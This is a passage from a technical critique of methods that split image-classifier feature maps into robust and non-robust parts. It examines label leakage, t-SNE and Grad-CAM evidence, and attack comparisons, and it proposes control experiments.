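The smooth change in the prediction follows almost entirely from the arithmetic. After the split, both networks usually apply a ReLU, pooling and one weighted sum. Each channel belongs wholly to one part, so if we ignore any normalisation layer, each part's contribution to the class scores scales with its share of the mixture. Suppose the robust part of a clean picture adds 6 points more to "deer" than to "bird", and the non-robust part adds 3 points more to "bird". If λ is the robust part's share, the mixture's "deer" score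 exceeds its "bird" score by 6λ − 3(1 − λ) = 9λ − 3, so the prediction changes once, at λ = 1/3. If an attack changes the two figures to 2 and 5, the prediction changes at λ = 5/7 instead.

Any two feature maps with different predictions would give a similar transition, including those of a photograph of a deer and a photograph of a bird. At the midpoint, λ = 1/2, the mixture is half of the original feature map, so it should yield much the same picture as the full map.

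### What the t-SNE plots show

A second kind of picture shows many inputs at once. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. Kim and colleagues used it to plot the robust and non-robust parts of VGG-16's representations of CIFAR-10 images. The robust parts form a separate cluster for each of the ten classes, while the non-robust parts are partly disorganised. Under a PGD attack, the robust clusters remain and the non-robust parts become more jumbled. The plots for three other attacks look similar.

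To see what such a plot can establish, let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the features of pictures i and j. t-SNE first turns the distances into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2s_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2s_i^2}} .$$

The scale $s_i$ controls how far point i's neighbourhood reaches, and t-SNE sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It averages the i-to-j and j-to-i probabilities. Then it moves the points on the plane until probabilities computed from their positions match these averages as closely as possible, measured by KL divergence.

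If the features form well-separated round clusters, t-SNE will show them. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that clear clusters in the plot do not imply well-separated clusters in the features. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, so the result does not change. Suppose pictures of the same class are at distance 1 and pictures of different classes at distance 3. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10 and 10.39, so the classes are barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. The order of each point's neighbours does not change, so the robust plot is better evidence about which pictures are nearest to each other than about how far apart the classes are.

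Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers inside a cluster. An attack could therefore move some robust parts far from their class without the plot showing it.

The disorganised plots are also inconclusive. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives examples of real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE fails to show, even with tuning. So the non-robust parts could carry more class information than is visible in their plots.

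The masks can also create clusters by themselves, because the method uses each picture's correct label to choose its robust channels and sets all the others to zero. Suppose every activation were 1 in every picture, so the activations contained no information. If the method kept channels 1–10 for dogs and 11–20 for cats, the squared distance would be 0 between two dogs and 20 between a dog and a cat. t-SNE would then show two perfect clusters, created entirely by label leakage. Plotting the masks without the activations would show how much of the published clustering arises this way.

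### Are non-robust features recognisable?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". One of their control experiments, which repeated the activation-matching experiment described earlier with a standardly trained network, supports this for standard networks. The adjusted pictures still looked mostly like the unrelated ones they started from. Networks trained on the adjusted pictures nevertheless reached good accuracy on clean pictures, with almost no robustness, so the adjusted pictures evidently contained useful information that people could not see.

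Goh looked for useful but fragile features in a simpler setting, linear classifiers that tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Among the main directions in which the pictures vary, the ones with finer detail were both less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly useful but fragile. Goh could build such a feature by adding up many weak, fragile directions, but there is no obvious reason for the sum to look like an object.

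Kim and colleagues present their pictures as evidence against the view of Ilyas and colleagues, but the two groups studied different networks. Kim and colleagues split the representations of adversarially trained networks, which may largely lack the features that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The features that the bottleneck method classifies as non-robust in these networks could be ordinary, visible evidence for another class.

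Adversarial training also makes visualisations recognisable without splitting the representation. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised single activations in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 networks, with no regulariser. After adversarial training, maximising an activation produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, from many different starting images. After standard training, the result was usually meaningless or close to the starting image, and regularisers improved it only somewhat. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast, even when the training attack takes a single step. Engstrom and colleagues did not sort the activations by robustness, so recognisable pictures are roughly what one would expect from any group of channels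 in an adversarially trained network, including the non-robust part.

The choice of channels can explain which object appears. If the head predicts "frog" from the non-robust part, the active channels in that part must, on balance, support "frog". Maximising them in an adversarially trained network should produce an image resembling a frog, whether or not the channels are fragile. The image and the printed prediction are therefore not independent evidence.

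The pictures add to the printed label because they suggest that the evidence for "frog" in these networks has a visible form. That counts against a general claim that whatever drives adversarial errors must be invisible. It does not refute the claim that Ilyas and colleagues made about standard networks. Kim and colleagues could not test that claim directly because their method failed to separate the parts in standard networks.

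### Attention maps of a learned mask

Kim, Cho and colleagues illustrated FSR, their learned mask described earlier, with a different kind of picture, a Grad-CAM heat map. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how strongly it affects a class score and adds up the weighted channels to show where in the image the evidence for that class lies.

In Kim, Cho and colleagues' CIFAR-10 examples, the robust part of an attacked horse picture highlights the leg, and the non-robust part highlights regions that have little to do with the horse. After recalibration, the non-robust part highlights the horse's body. They take this as a sign that recalibration recovers useful evidence that the robust part had missed.

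The maps are coarse. Each cell in ResNet-18's 4×4 grid corresponds to an 8×8-pixel block, so a leg and a body may differ by only a few cells. The training losses also favour this outcome, since they train the non-robust part to predict a wrong class and the corrected part to predict the right one.

These maps can't show whether non-robust features are recognisable, because a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it looks like. If a patch of background is bright, the channels could be responding to a visible texture there or to an invisible perturbation. Maps from a random mask would at least show whether the pattern depends on the learned split. Kim, Cho and colleagues tried a random mask, but only to compare accuracy. With it, the network withstood all four of their standard attacks on 46.77% of pictures, 1.57 percentage points below the result with the learned mask.

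### What a controlled study would need

A fair test would choose pictures at random and visualise four things for each: the robust part, the non-robust part, a random set of channels of the same size, and a random set from which the head predicts the same wrong class as it does from the non-robust part. People would then name the object in each image without a caption and without knowing which of the four it showed. If they saw a frog as often in the second random set as in the non-robust part, the frog would reflect the prediction rather than the fragility of the channels.

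The study would also have to include networks trained in the standard way, with and without regularisers. For these networks, the researchers would need another way to choose the channels, such as measuring how much each one changes under attack.

No one appears to have run such a test on separated parts, but researchers have carefully tested feature visualisation in general on people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a channel and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Channels that looked especially easy to interpret gave slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, but the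 difference was not significant. Hand-picking channels may therefore make little difference, although the study does not address the hand-picking of attacked pictures.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested people on a harder task, and they scored 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no images. One possible reason is that a network processes synthetic images along very different paths from natural ones through most of its layers, as *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found. So a synthetic image can look like a frog without showing how the network processes photographs of frogs.

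*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the closest study to the one needed. It tested 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine networks, including a ResNet-50 with standard training and one with adversarial training, with at least 63 participants per network. Synthetic images helped people interpret units significantly more in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the standard one, although natural photographs were still much more helpful. Because the units were chosen at random, this gain came from the training and not from sorting the representation into robust and non-robust parts.

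## How well does each part predict the class?

In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the robust part predicts the class much better than the whole feature map it comes from. For each test picture, they fitted the noise to the clean version using the correct label, then gave the head either the robust or the non-robust part, with the other part's channels set to zero. They also attacked the picture and split the new feature map with the same mask, without refitting the noise. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on clean pictures, and the second is accuracy under PGD:

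| Network and dataset | Whole feature map | Robust part | Non-robust part |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.73% / 44.71% | 99.87% / 99.38% | 34.82% / 20.64% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90.35% / 48.92% | 99.76% / 97.91% | 57.09% / 32.18% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 33.98% / 16.13% | 83.11% / 77.59% | 7.50% / 4.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 82.56% / 51.63% | 98.66% / 96.61% | 44.67% / 29.44% |
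| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | 93.53% / 61.09% | 99.44% / 96.33% | 70.43% / 45.79% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 43.13% / 18.84% | 96.35% / 90.37% | 6.07% / 2.83% |

The non-robust part is a weak predictor but a real one. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues point out that the robust part stays accurate under attack while the non-robust part becomes much less accurate. But the whole feature map gets worse too, so the second observation is weaker than it looks. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the non-robust part keeps 59% of its clean accuracy under PGD, and the whole map keeps 56%. Under the CW attack, the non-robust part loses more, falling to 13.66% accuracy (39% of its clean accuracy), while the whole map falls to 40.32% (51%). On Tiny-ImageNet under CW, the whole map loses more, keeping 35% of its clean accuracy while the non-robust part keeps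 54%.

The robust part's accuracy is harder to explain. VGG-16 gets 20.27% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, and the figures imply that the robust part gets at least 99% of these misclassified pictures right. Yet the method only removes channels, so the robust part contains nothing that the whole feature map lacks. With WideResNet-28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, removing channels more than doubles the accuracy.

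Kim and colleagues fitted each mask with the correct label, so the label helped determine which channels the mask removed from each picture. Those channels may have been misleading the head, which would explain the jump, but a rule that could identify them from the picture alone would itself be a nearly perfect classifier. Schulz and colleagues saw a similar jump, which disappeared once they predicted the noise without the label.

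### How a mask can supply the answer

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, A and B, and four channels contribute +2, +1, −3 and −1.5 to the score of A over B. The total is −1.5, so the head predicts B, but the picture shows A.

As the earlier analysis of the loss showed, a channel can count as robust only if extra noise in it helps the supplied label, which with a ReLU after the noise means that the channel favours that label. If the label is A, only the first two channels can pass. If someone supplies B instead, only the last two can. Assuming that every channel that can pass does so, the verdicts are:

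| Channel | Contribution to A over B | Verdict when the label is A | Verdict when the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | Robust | Non-robust |
| 2 | +1 | Robust | Non-robust |
| 3 | −3 | Non-robust | Robust |
| 4 | −1.5 | Non-robust | Robust |
| Total of the robust part | | +3, so A | −4.5, so B |

The robust part predicts whichever class a picture is labeled with, so its accuracy would be 100% even with random labels, on any set of pictures for which both classes have some support.

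The same selection lowers the non-robust part's accuracy. If another picture of A has contributions of +4, +2, −3 and −1.5, the whole feature map gives +1.5 and the head is right. The non-robust part gives −4.5 and is wrong because the mask has removed every channel that supports A, so the error is weak evidence of how predictive the remaining channels are in general. The non-robust part's accuracy of 34.82% could arise in the same way.

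This analysis is based on the published procedure, and the actual fit is bound to be less exact. Some favourable channels will fall short of the threshold, and with ten classes a channel can support several at once. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so the selected channels have to favour the correct class over 199 others, which may be why the robust part of VGG-16 reaches only 83.11% on it.

Supplying the label also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that when β, the weight of the information penalty, exceeds 5.0, the non-robust part becomes more accurate than the robust part in some networks. They also find that the number of robust channels falls as β grows. A mask that passes very few channels may leave the head too little evidence for any class, so the robust part's lower accuracy fits both explanations.

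### What the attacked pictures add

The best defense of Kim and colleagues is that they fitted the mask before the attack, so it could not adapt to the perturbation. The channels it selected still gave the right class for 99.38% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with VGG-16. If those channels were fragile, we would expect the attack to make them predict the wrong class.

That is a reasonable argument, and it does rule out one kind of cheating. But the mask still carries the label it was given, and the attack does not change the label. The selection also gives the robust part a large head start. In the second example above, the robust part favours A by 6 points and the whole feature map by only 1.5. Suppose an attack lowers every channel's contribution by the same 0.5:

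| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feature map | +1.5, so A | −0.5, so B |
| Robust part | +6, so A | +5, so A |
| Non-robust part | −4.5, so B | −5.5, so B |

All four channels are equally fragile here, but the robust part still predicts the correct class under attack when the whole network fails, because the robust part has a larger margin. This larger margin could also explain the stable accuracy in the published table. The published attacks targeted the whole network, so a fairer test would keep the mask in place and attack the robust part directly.

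A more modest reply is that Kim and colleagues do not propose the robust part as a usable classifier, and that its accuracy shows the network holds evidence for the right class even when its final answer is wrong. In the first example, channels 1 and 2 do support A, but the network also holds evidence for B, which the same procedure would find if given the label B. The more interesting claim is that the evidence for the correct class is more robust than the evidence for other classes, and testing it requires running the procedure with both correct and incorrect labels.

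### Label leakage in explanation methods

This problem has come up before in research on explaining classifiers. Explanation methods usually score the features of an input, keep the highest-scoring ones, and check how well those predict the label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that if a method uses the correct label to choose features, those features can predict the label better than the full input does.

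Their proof uses a small example. Let $x_1$ be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 with probability $x_1/2+1/4$ and 0 otherwise. A second feature, $x_2$, always equals one half and is useless. The method may show only one of the two features, and it knows the label. Take $x_1=0.2$, so that the label is 1 with probability 0.35:

- If the label is 0, the method shows $x_1$. An ideal predictor gives label 0 a probability of 0.65, the same as with the full input.
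- If the label is 1, the method hides $x_1$ and shows $x_2$. The predictor now has nothing to go on, so it gives label 1 a probability of 0.5. With the full input it would have given 0.35.

The method hides $x_1$ exactly when $x_1$ is evidence against the label. Averaged over all values of $x_1$, the cross-entropy is 0.65 with both features and 0.55 with one. The predictor works correctly and doesn't need to infer anything from which feature was selected. It only has to use the selected evidence as if the label hadn't influenced the selection, as the head does with the robust part.

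The same paper also shows that when a method selects features using only the input, an ideal predictor can't do better on average with those features than with the full input, because they contain no more information about the label. A real head is not ideal, so a mask chosen without the label could improve its accuracy somewhat. But an improvement from 79.73% to 99.87% would require the feature map to contain the necessary information and the mask to select nearly all of it.

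Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath then tested seven explanation methods that depend on a chosen class, using heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When given the correct label, many of the methods found subsets of features that predicted the class better than the full input did. This improvement is more likely to come from label leakage than from errors in the model that scored the subsets, because two methods that don't use the label showed little or no improvement under the same scoring. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 and 5,000 test images, showed the same pattern.

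The simplest fix is to use the network's predicted class instead of the correct one. That stops the correct label from leaking, but the selection can still exaggerate the predicted class. In the first four-channel example, the prediction is B, so the method would keep channels 3 and 4 and return B with more confidence. If the bottleneck method behaves as in this example, its robust part would then score close to the network's 79.73% on CIFAR-10.

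A better remedy is to judge a selection by how well it preserves the probabilities of all the classes. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath measure this with the KL divergence between the probabilities given the full input and those given the selected features. For example, dropping "denies" from "denies chest pain" in a discharge note might make a readmission look 80% likely when the full note implies 55%, so a selection that has to preserve the 55% cannot drop the word. The bottleneck method could do the same by replacing its cross-entropy with the KL divergence between the head's output before and after the noise, which would remove the need for a label.

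### Leakage without the label

A mask can reveal an answer by hiding contrary evidence, but it can also act as a code for the answer, which doesn't require the correct label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems that train a selector network, which chooses features, together with a predictor network, which sees only the chosen features. The selector can classify the picture itself and signal the class through the features it chooses. With ten digits, it could show pixel 1 for every "0", pixel 2 for every "1" and so on, and the predictor would only need to learn which pixel stands for which digit.

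One such system, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits while showing the predictor a single pixel. To show that the choice of pixel encoded the digit, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on pictures with randomly chosen pixels hidden. Random masks contain no information about the digit, so EVAL-X learns to use only the values of the visible pixels. It classified 11.4% of digits correctly from L2X's selections. They also built a selector, REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

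However, EVAL-X would not be enough to rule out leakage in the 2021 results. It stops a predictor from inferring the class from the mask itself, but it does not account for how the evidence was selected. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath used the same kind of predictor, trained on random masks, when they found leakage from the correct label. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) later proved that EVAL-X and two other common scores do not reliably rank explanations without hidden information above those with it. The paper proposes a new score, STRIPE-X, that does.

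The choice of replacement for the missing features also matters. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, explain that a fixed replacement such as zero makes it easy to tell which features were masked. If a café's profit depends on whether the day is warm, a selector can set the temperature reading to zero on every warm day. The predictor then learns that zero means warm, although the mask marks temperature as unused. *Hide&Seek* instead fills the gaps with values drawn at random from the data, which are much harder to recognise as replacements. For a separated feature map, one could fill each removed channel with the same channel's activations from a randomly chosen picture.

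### Accuracies when the mask does not use the label

Masks that work without the label at test time give much weaker results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) discusses two such defences, CAS and CIFS, which suppress the channels they classify as non-robust in each picture. Like the bottleneck method, they are based on the assumption that some channels are the problem, but they have to identify those channels without the label. In the comparison by Kim, Cho and colleagues, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.11% with adversarial training alone, 44.23% with CAS and 43.94% with CIFS. The networks and attacks differ from those of the 2021 paper, but one would expect a much larger gain if a network could identify its own robust channels as well as the label-fitted masks seem to.

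FSR, the learned mask of Kim, Cho and colleagues, offers a closer comparison, because they scored its parts separately. The first two columns give the accuracy when the head receives each part of an attacked picture, and the last two give the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier:

| Part | Four standard attacks | AutoAttack | 5 neighbours | 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust part | 47.89% | 45.82% | 66.21% | 61.58% |
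| Non-robust part | 33.11% | 28.39% | 54.69% | 53.89% |
| Non-robust part after recalibration | 46.93% | 44.52% | 66.34% | 65.64% |
| Whole output of the module | 48.34% | 46.41% | 70.91% | 65.88% |

Here the robust part scores slightly below the whole, as one would expect of a part that contains most of the useful evidence and receives no outside help. However, the whole in this table includes the recalibrated activations, so it is not quite equivalent to the whole feature map in the 2021 results.

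The non-robust part is clearly worse than the robust part, but it gets 28.39% right under AutoAttack, nearly three times the rate of guessing. FSR trains this part to make an auxiliary classifier choose a wrong class, so even deliberate training did not remove the evidence for the right one. (By contrast, the part that H-SPLID discards scored no better than guessing on its two-digit pictures.)

Kim, Cho and colleagues take the 17-point gap between the two parts as a sign that the separation works. The gap does show that the mask sorts activations by how much they help the head under attack. But they would also need each part's accuracy on clean pictures, which they don't report, to show that one part is more fragile than the other. A non-robust part that scored 30% on clean pictures would be a poor predictor that an attack barely affects, while one that scored 80% would be a good predictor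 that fails under attack.

A random mask would also be a useful baseline. The random-mask test by Kim, Cho and colleagues doesn't provide one, because they scored the complete network, including recalibration, rather than a randomly chosen part by itself.

### The existing head and a new classifier

The last two columns of the FSR table answer a different question from the first two. When the head receives a part, its accuracy measures what this network does with that part. A nearest-neighbour classifier ignores the head and measures how closely the features resemble those of clean pictures of the same class. It finds the k clean pictures whose features are most similar to the new ones and lets them vote, with

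$$s_c=\sum_{i\in N_k}e^{\cos(f,v_i)/\gamma}\,\mathbf 1(c_i=c).$$

Here f is the part being classified, $v_i$ is the feature vector of neighbour i, $c_i$ is its class, and $N_k$ is the set of k neighbours. The cosine is larger for more similar features, and γ controls how much extra weight the most similar neighbours get. The predicted class is the one with the highest score $s_c$.

Which part predicts the class best depends on the classifier. With the head, the robust part beats the recalibrated part by 1.3 points under AutoAttack. With a 20-nearest-neighbour classifier, the recalibrated part beats the robust part by 4.1 points and nearly matches the whole representation. The non-robust part's accuracy is also much higher, at about 54%. The paper does not specify the attack used for the nearest-neighbour figures, so they are not directly comparable with the head's accuracies, and a weaker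 attack might explain some of the increase.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally proves that a new classifier may be able to read information from a representation even though changing that information would not affect the existing classifier's output. For example, a channel can perfectly indicate the class but have a weight of zero in the head.

The existing head's accuracy on a part can also understate how well that part predicts the class, even if the head uses the part. Suppose the part raises the score for A relative to B by 0.4 in every picture of A and lowers it by 0.4 in every picture of B, and the head adds a constant of −1. The other channels might offset the constant in the full feature map. When they are set to zero, the totals are −0.6 and −1.4, so the head predicts B every time and gets half of a balanced test set right. A new classifier trained on the part would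 learn to put the boundary at zero and get everything right. The existing head wasn't trained on feature maps with most channels missing, so its low accuracy could be due to the unfamiliar input.

Training a new classifier on each part would avoid that problem but could make leakage worse. If deer pictures tend to keep one set of channels and frog pictures another, the new classifier can learn to tell them apart by which channels are zero, ignoring the activations. If the masks were fitted using the correct label, it might reach almost 100% accuracy on both parts, because the channels missing from one are present in the other. Even FSR's masks could reveal the class this way, so the nearest-neighbour figures may partly reflect this effect.

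A third option is to train the new classifier on feature maps with randomly removed channels, as EVAL-X does with pixels. The classifier would learn to handle missing channels without learning to link any particular pattern of missing channels to a class. This would suit FSR's parts well, but the 2021 parts would still need masks fitted without the test picture's label.

Showing that certain channels cause this network's mistakes requires using the existing head, but showing that they contain robust information about the class requires a new classifier and masks that do not themselves reveal the class.

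### Controls that would settle the matter

Kim and colleagues report the accuracies in their table without a control for the label. Several such controls would take little compute, because the networks already exist and each fit takes only 200 steps.

A useful test would fit the noise to each picture again with a randomly chosen wrong label and record how often the robust part predicts that label. If it does so for nearly every picture, the 99.87% reflects the label that the method received. If it rarely does, the network's evidence for the correct class does differ from its evidence for other classes. The same masks could then be applied to pictures attacked with PGD. If the robust part fitted to the wrong label also keeps its prediction, stability under attack would no longer count as a sign of robustness. Both tests would be worth repeating with each picture's most likely wrong class,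 which probably has more channels in its favour than a random one.

A control with random masks would keep, for each picture, as many randomly chosen channels as the robust part contains, and do the same for the non-robust part. This would measure how much accuracy the head loses simply because channels are missing. If a random set the size of the non-robust part scored about 35% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures with VGG-16, the non-robust part's 34.82% would not be unusual. The random sets should also match the fitted ones in natural variance, because the method's threshold favours channels where it is high.

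One could test the method by fitting the noise to training pictures, marking the channels that most often come out as robust, and applying this single mask to every test picture. Because the mask is the same for every picture, it cannot carry information about any one picture's label. If the selected channels kept more of their accuracy under attack than a random set of channels did, that would be good evidence that the method had found robust channels.

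A single mask for all pictures might fail only because the method allows a channel to be robust for one picture and non-robust for another. One could instead train a small network, as Schulz and colleagues did, to predict each picture's noise scales from its feature map, and test it on pictures whose labels it has never seen. Swapping masks between test pictures would also help. If a deer picture is classified as "frog" with a frog picture's mask but still as "deer" with another deer picture's mask, the masks contain information about the class.

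The most direct measurement would use the masks without the activations. For VGG-16, each mask is a list of 512 zeros and ones, so a simple classifier could be trained on these lists and then tested on masks fitted with wrong labels. If it predicts the wrong label used in the fit, the mask contains that label, whereas if it predicts the true class, the mask contains information about the picture.

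## Does the non-robust part cause adversarial errors?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the non-robust part does cause adversarial errors. For their main evidence, they attacked each test picture, fitted the noise again on the attacked version, and kept the pictures that the network then got wrong. When the head received only the non-robust part, it returned the same wrong class as the whole network for 93% to 98% of these pictures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and for 56% to 66% on Tiny-ImageNet. A wrong class picked at random would match about 11% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and about 0.5% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet.

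These figures look strong, but most of the agreement follows from how the method makes the split.

### Why the non-robust part agrees with the error

As with the mixtures of the two parts, the class scores of the parts roughly add up to the network's scores. Let y be the true class, w the wrong class that the network returns, and $s_c$ the score of class c. Then

$$s_w(Z_{nr})-s_y(Z_{nr})=\big[s_w(Z)-s_y(Z)\big]+\big[s_y(Z_r)-s_w(Z_r)\big].$$

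The first bracket is positive because the network made the error. The second is positive whenever the robust part predicts y, which it nearly always does on CIFAR-10 because the method fits the mask using the correct label. When both are positive, the non-robust part must score w higher than y. With only two classes, agreement would be 100% regardless of how the channels behave under attack.

With more classes, a third class can win. Suppose an attacked deer picture has these scores:

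| | Deer | Frog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust part | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Non-robust part | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Whole feature map | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The network and the non-robust part both return "frog". If the robust part had given frog 4 points and bird 1, with the same totals, the non-robust part would have returned "bird". Tiny-ImageNet has 199 wrong classes, many of them similar, so the two probably return different classes more often there.

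The selected pictures also include errors that no attack caused, because the only stated condition is that the network misclassifies the attacked picture. VGG-16 misclassifies 66% of clean Tiny-ImageNet pictures and 84% after PGD. If PGD corrects few of the original mistakes, nearly four-fifths of the pictures in that comparison were already misclassified before the attack. It would be useful to measure agreement on clean mistakes alone, because if it is just as high there, it has little to do with attacks.

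To find the cause of an error, one has to change something and see whether the error goes away. One could take the attacked feature map, put back the clean activations in one group of channels, and run the head again. In the next example, the numbers are the lead of "deer" over "bird":

| Feature map | Robust channels | Non-robust channels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +6 | −3 | +3, so deer |
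| Attacked | +2 | −5 | −3, so bird |
| Attacked, non-robust channels restored | +2 | −3 | −1, so bird |
| Attacked, robust channels restored | +6 | −5 | +1, so deer |

The non-robust part gives the same wrong prediction as the full network here, but two-thirds of the attack's damage is in the robust channels, and only restoring those channels removes the error. Kim and colleagues do not report such a test, although they already had all the feature maps and masks it needs.

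### The Taylor argument

Their theoretical case is the first-order (Taylor) expansion mentioned earlier, in which the non-robust channels supply the error term. If F is the head's output, it amounts to

$$F(Z+\sigma\cdot\varepsilon)\approx F(Z+\sigma_r\cdot\varepsilon)+\sum_{k\ \text{non-robust}}\sigma_k\varepsilon_k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_k},$$

where $\sigma_r$ keeps the noise in the robust channels and sets the rest to zero.

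The noise is large enough to make the expansion unreliable, and the algebra is also the same for both groups of channels. Swapping "robust" and "non-robust" gives an equally valid expansion in which the robust channels produce the error term. The robust channels have larger noise by definition, so if the slopes were equally steep, their error term would be larger too. Attributing the error to the non-robust channels alone therefore requires assuming that the robust ones are harmless.

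Random noise also behaves very differently from an attack. Suppose 400 channels each change a score by 0.01 when their noise is one standard deviation. With random signs, most of these changes cancel, and the total is typically about $0.01\times\sqrt{400}=0.2$. An adversary who could choose every sign would get 4. (A real attacker changes pixels and has less control over the channels than this.)

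### Attacks that enlarge gradients

The gradient experiment comes closer to an intervention. Kim and colleagues can't raise the non-robust noise directly, because it results from a fit, so they look for perturbations that make the loss more sensitive to the non-robust channels. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CW}}-\left\lVert\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{CW}}}{\partial Z_{nr}}\right\rVert_2 ,$$

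where $\mathcal L_{\text{CW}}$ is a Carlini–Wagner loss that combines the size of the perturbation with a penalty for failing to fool the network. The second term is a bonus for steep gradients in the non-robust channels. For comparison, they gave the bonus to the robust channels instead, and they also reversed it, so that the attack shrank the gradients. The label is no problem here, because an attacker may know it.

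The table gives the accuracy that remains after each attack. The networks had standard adversarial training except where it names MART:

| Network and dataset | Clean | CW, no bonus | Robust gradients enlarged | Non-robust gradients enlarged | Robust gradients shrunk | Non-robust gradients shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 40.3% | 35.9% | 27.4% | 74.6% | 67.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 45.5% | 28.9% | 17.1% | 79.5% | 74.8% |
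| WideResNet, SVHN | 93.5% | 40.7% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 93.4% | 88.0% |
| WideResNet, SVHN, MART | 94.1% | 42.3% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| WideResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 43.1% | 13.5% | 15.5% | 5.3% | 39.9% | 38.9% |

Enlarging the non-robust gradients did more damage than enlarging the robust ones in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training. On Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet, only enlarging the non-robust gradients clearly improved on the plain CW attack. This consistency supports Kim and colleagues, but the difference in damage ranges from 15.5 points down to 0.9, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN the channels classified as robust also help the attacker a great deal.

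The bonus may also work for a reason unrelated to fragility. Suppose there are two classes, the head gives the correct one a probability of p, and the loss depends on the difference between the two probabilities. Let $v_k$ measure how strongly channel k pushes the scores towards the correct class. Then the length of the gradient over any set S of channels is

$$2p(1-p)\,\lVert v_S\rVert .$$

The factor 2p(1 − p) is 0.02 when p is 0.99, 0.18 when p is 0.9, and 0.5 when p is 0.5. An attack can therefore enlarge the gradient in any set of channels by making the prediction less certain, and shrink it by keeping the prediction confident. The choice of set affects only $\lVert v_S\rVert$, which sets the weight of the bonus. If all channels were equally influential, a set of 400 would get twice the weight of a set of 100. This would explain why enlarging either gradient usually does damage, why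 shrinking either one leaves most predictions intact, and possibly why attacking one set does more damage than attacking the other.

Whether this happened depends on whether the loss uses probabilities or raw scores, which the formula doesn't specify. With raw scores, the heads of these networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient stays constant under most small changes and the bonus does almost nothing to guide the attack. A control would give the bonus to random sets of channels with the same $\lVert v_S\rVert$ as the non-robust set. If those sets did as much damage, the split would not matter.

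### The comparison with AutoAttack

Kim and colleagues also report that their attack lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack does. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16's accuracy was 27.4% under their attack and 42.0% under AutoAttack, while WideResNet's was 17.1% and 49.8%. However, the attacks had different limits. AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new attack and the CW attack had an $L_2$ limit of 0.01.

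The second limit, 0.01, can't be an ordinary $L_2$ distance. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 0.03 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.66. A distance of 0.01 would be about 166 times smaller, far too small to do this much damage to an adversarially trained network. If 0.01 is instead the average squared change per value, the typical change is 0.1, more than three times AutoAttack's limit of 0.03. The new attack might then do more damage simply because it is allowed to change the picture more.

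The AutoAttack figures look too high. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 40.9% on its own, so a complete AutoAttack run with the same settings could not leave it any higher. The CW attack is a fairer comparison because it used the same limit, and it reduced accuracy to 40.3%.

### A learned correction in place of the mask

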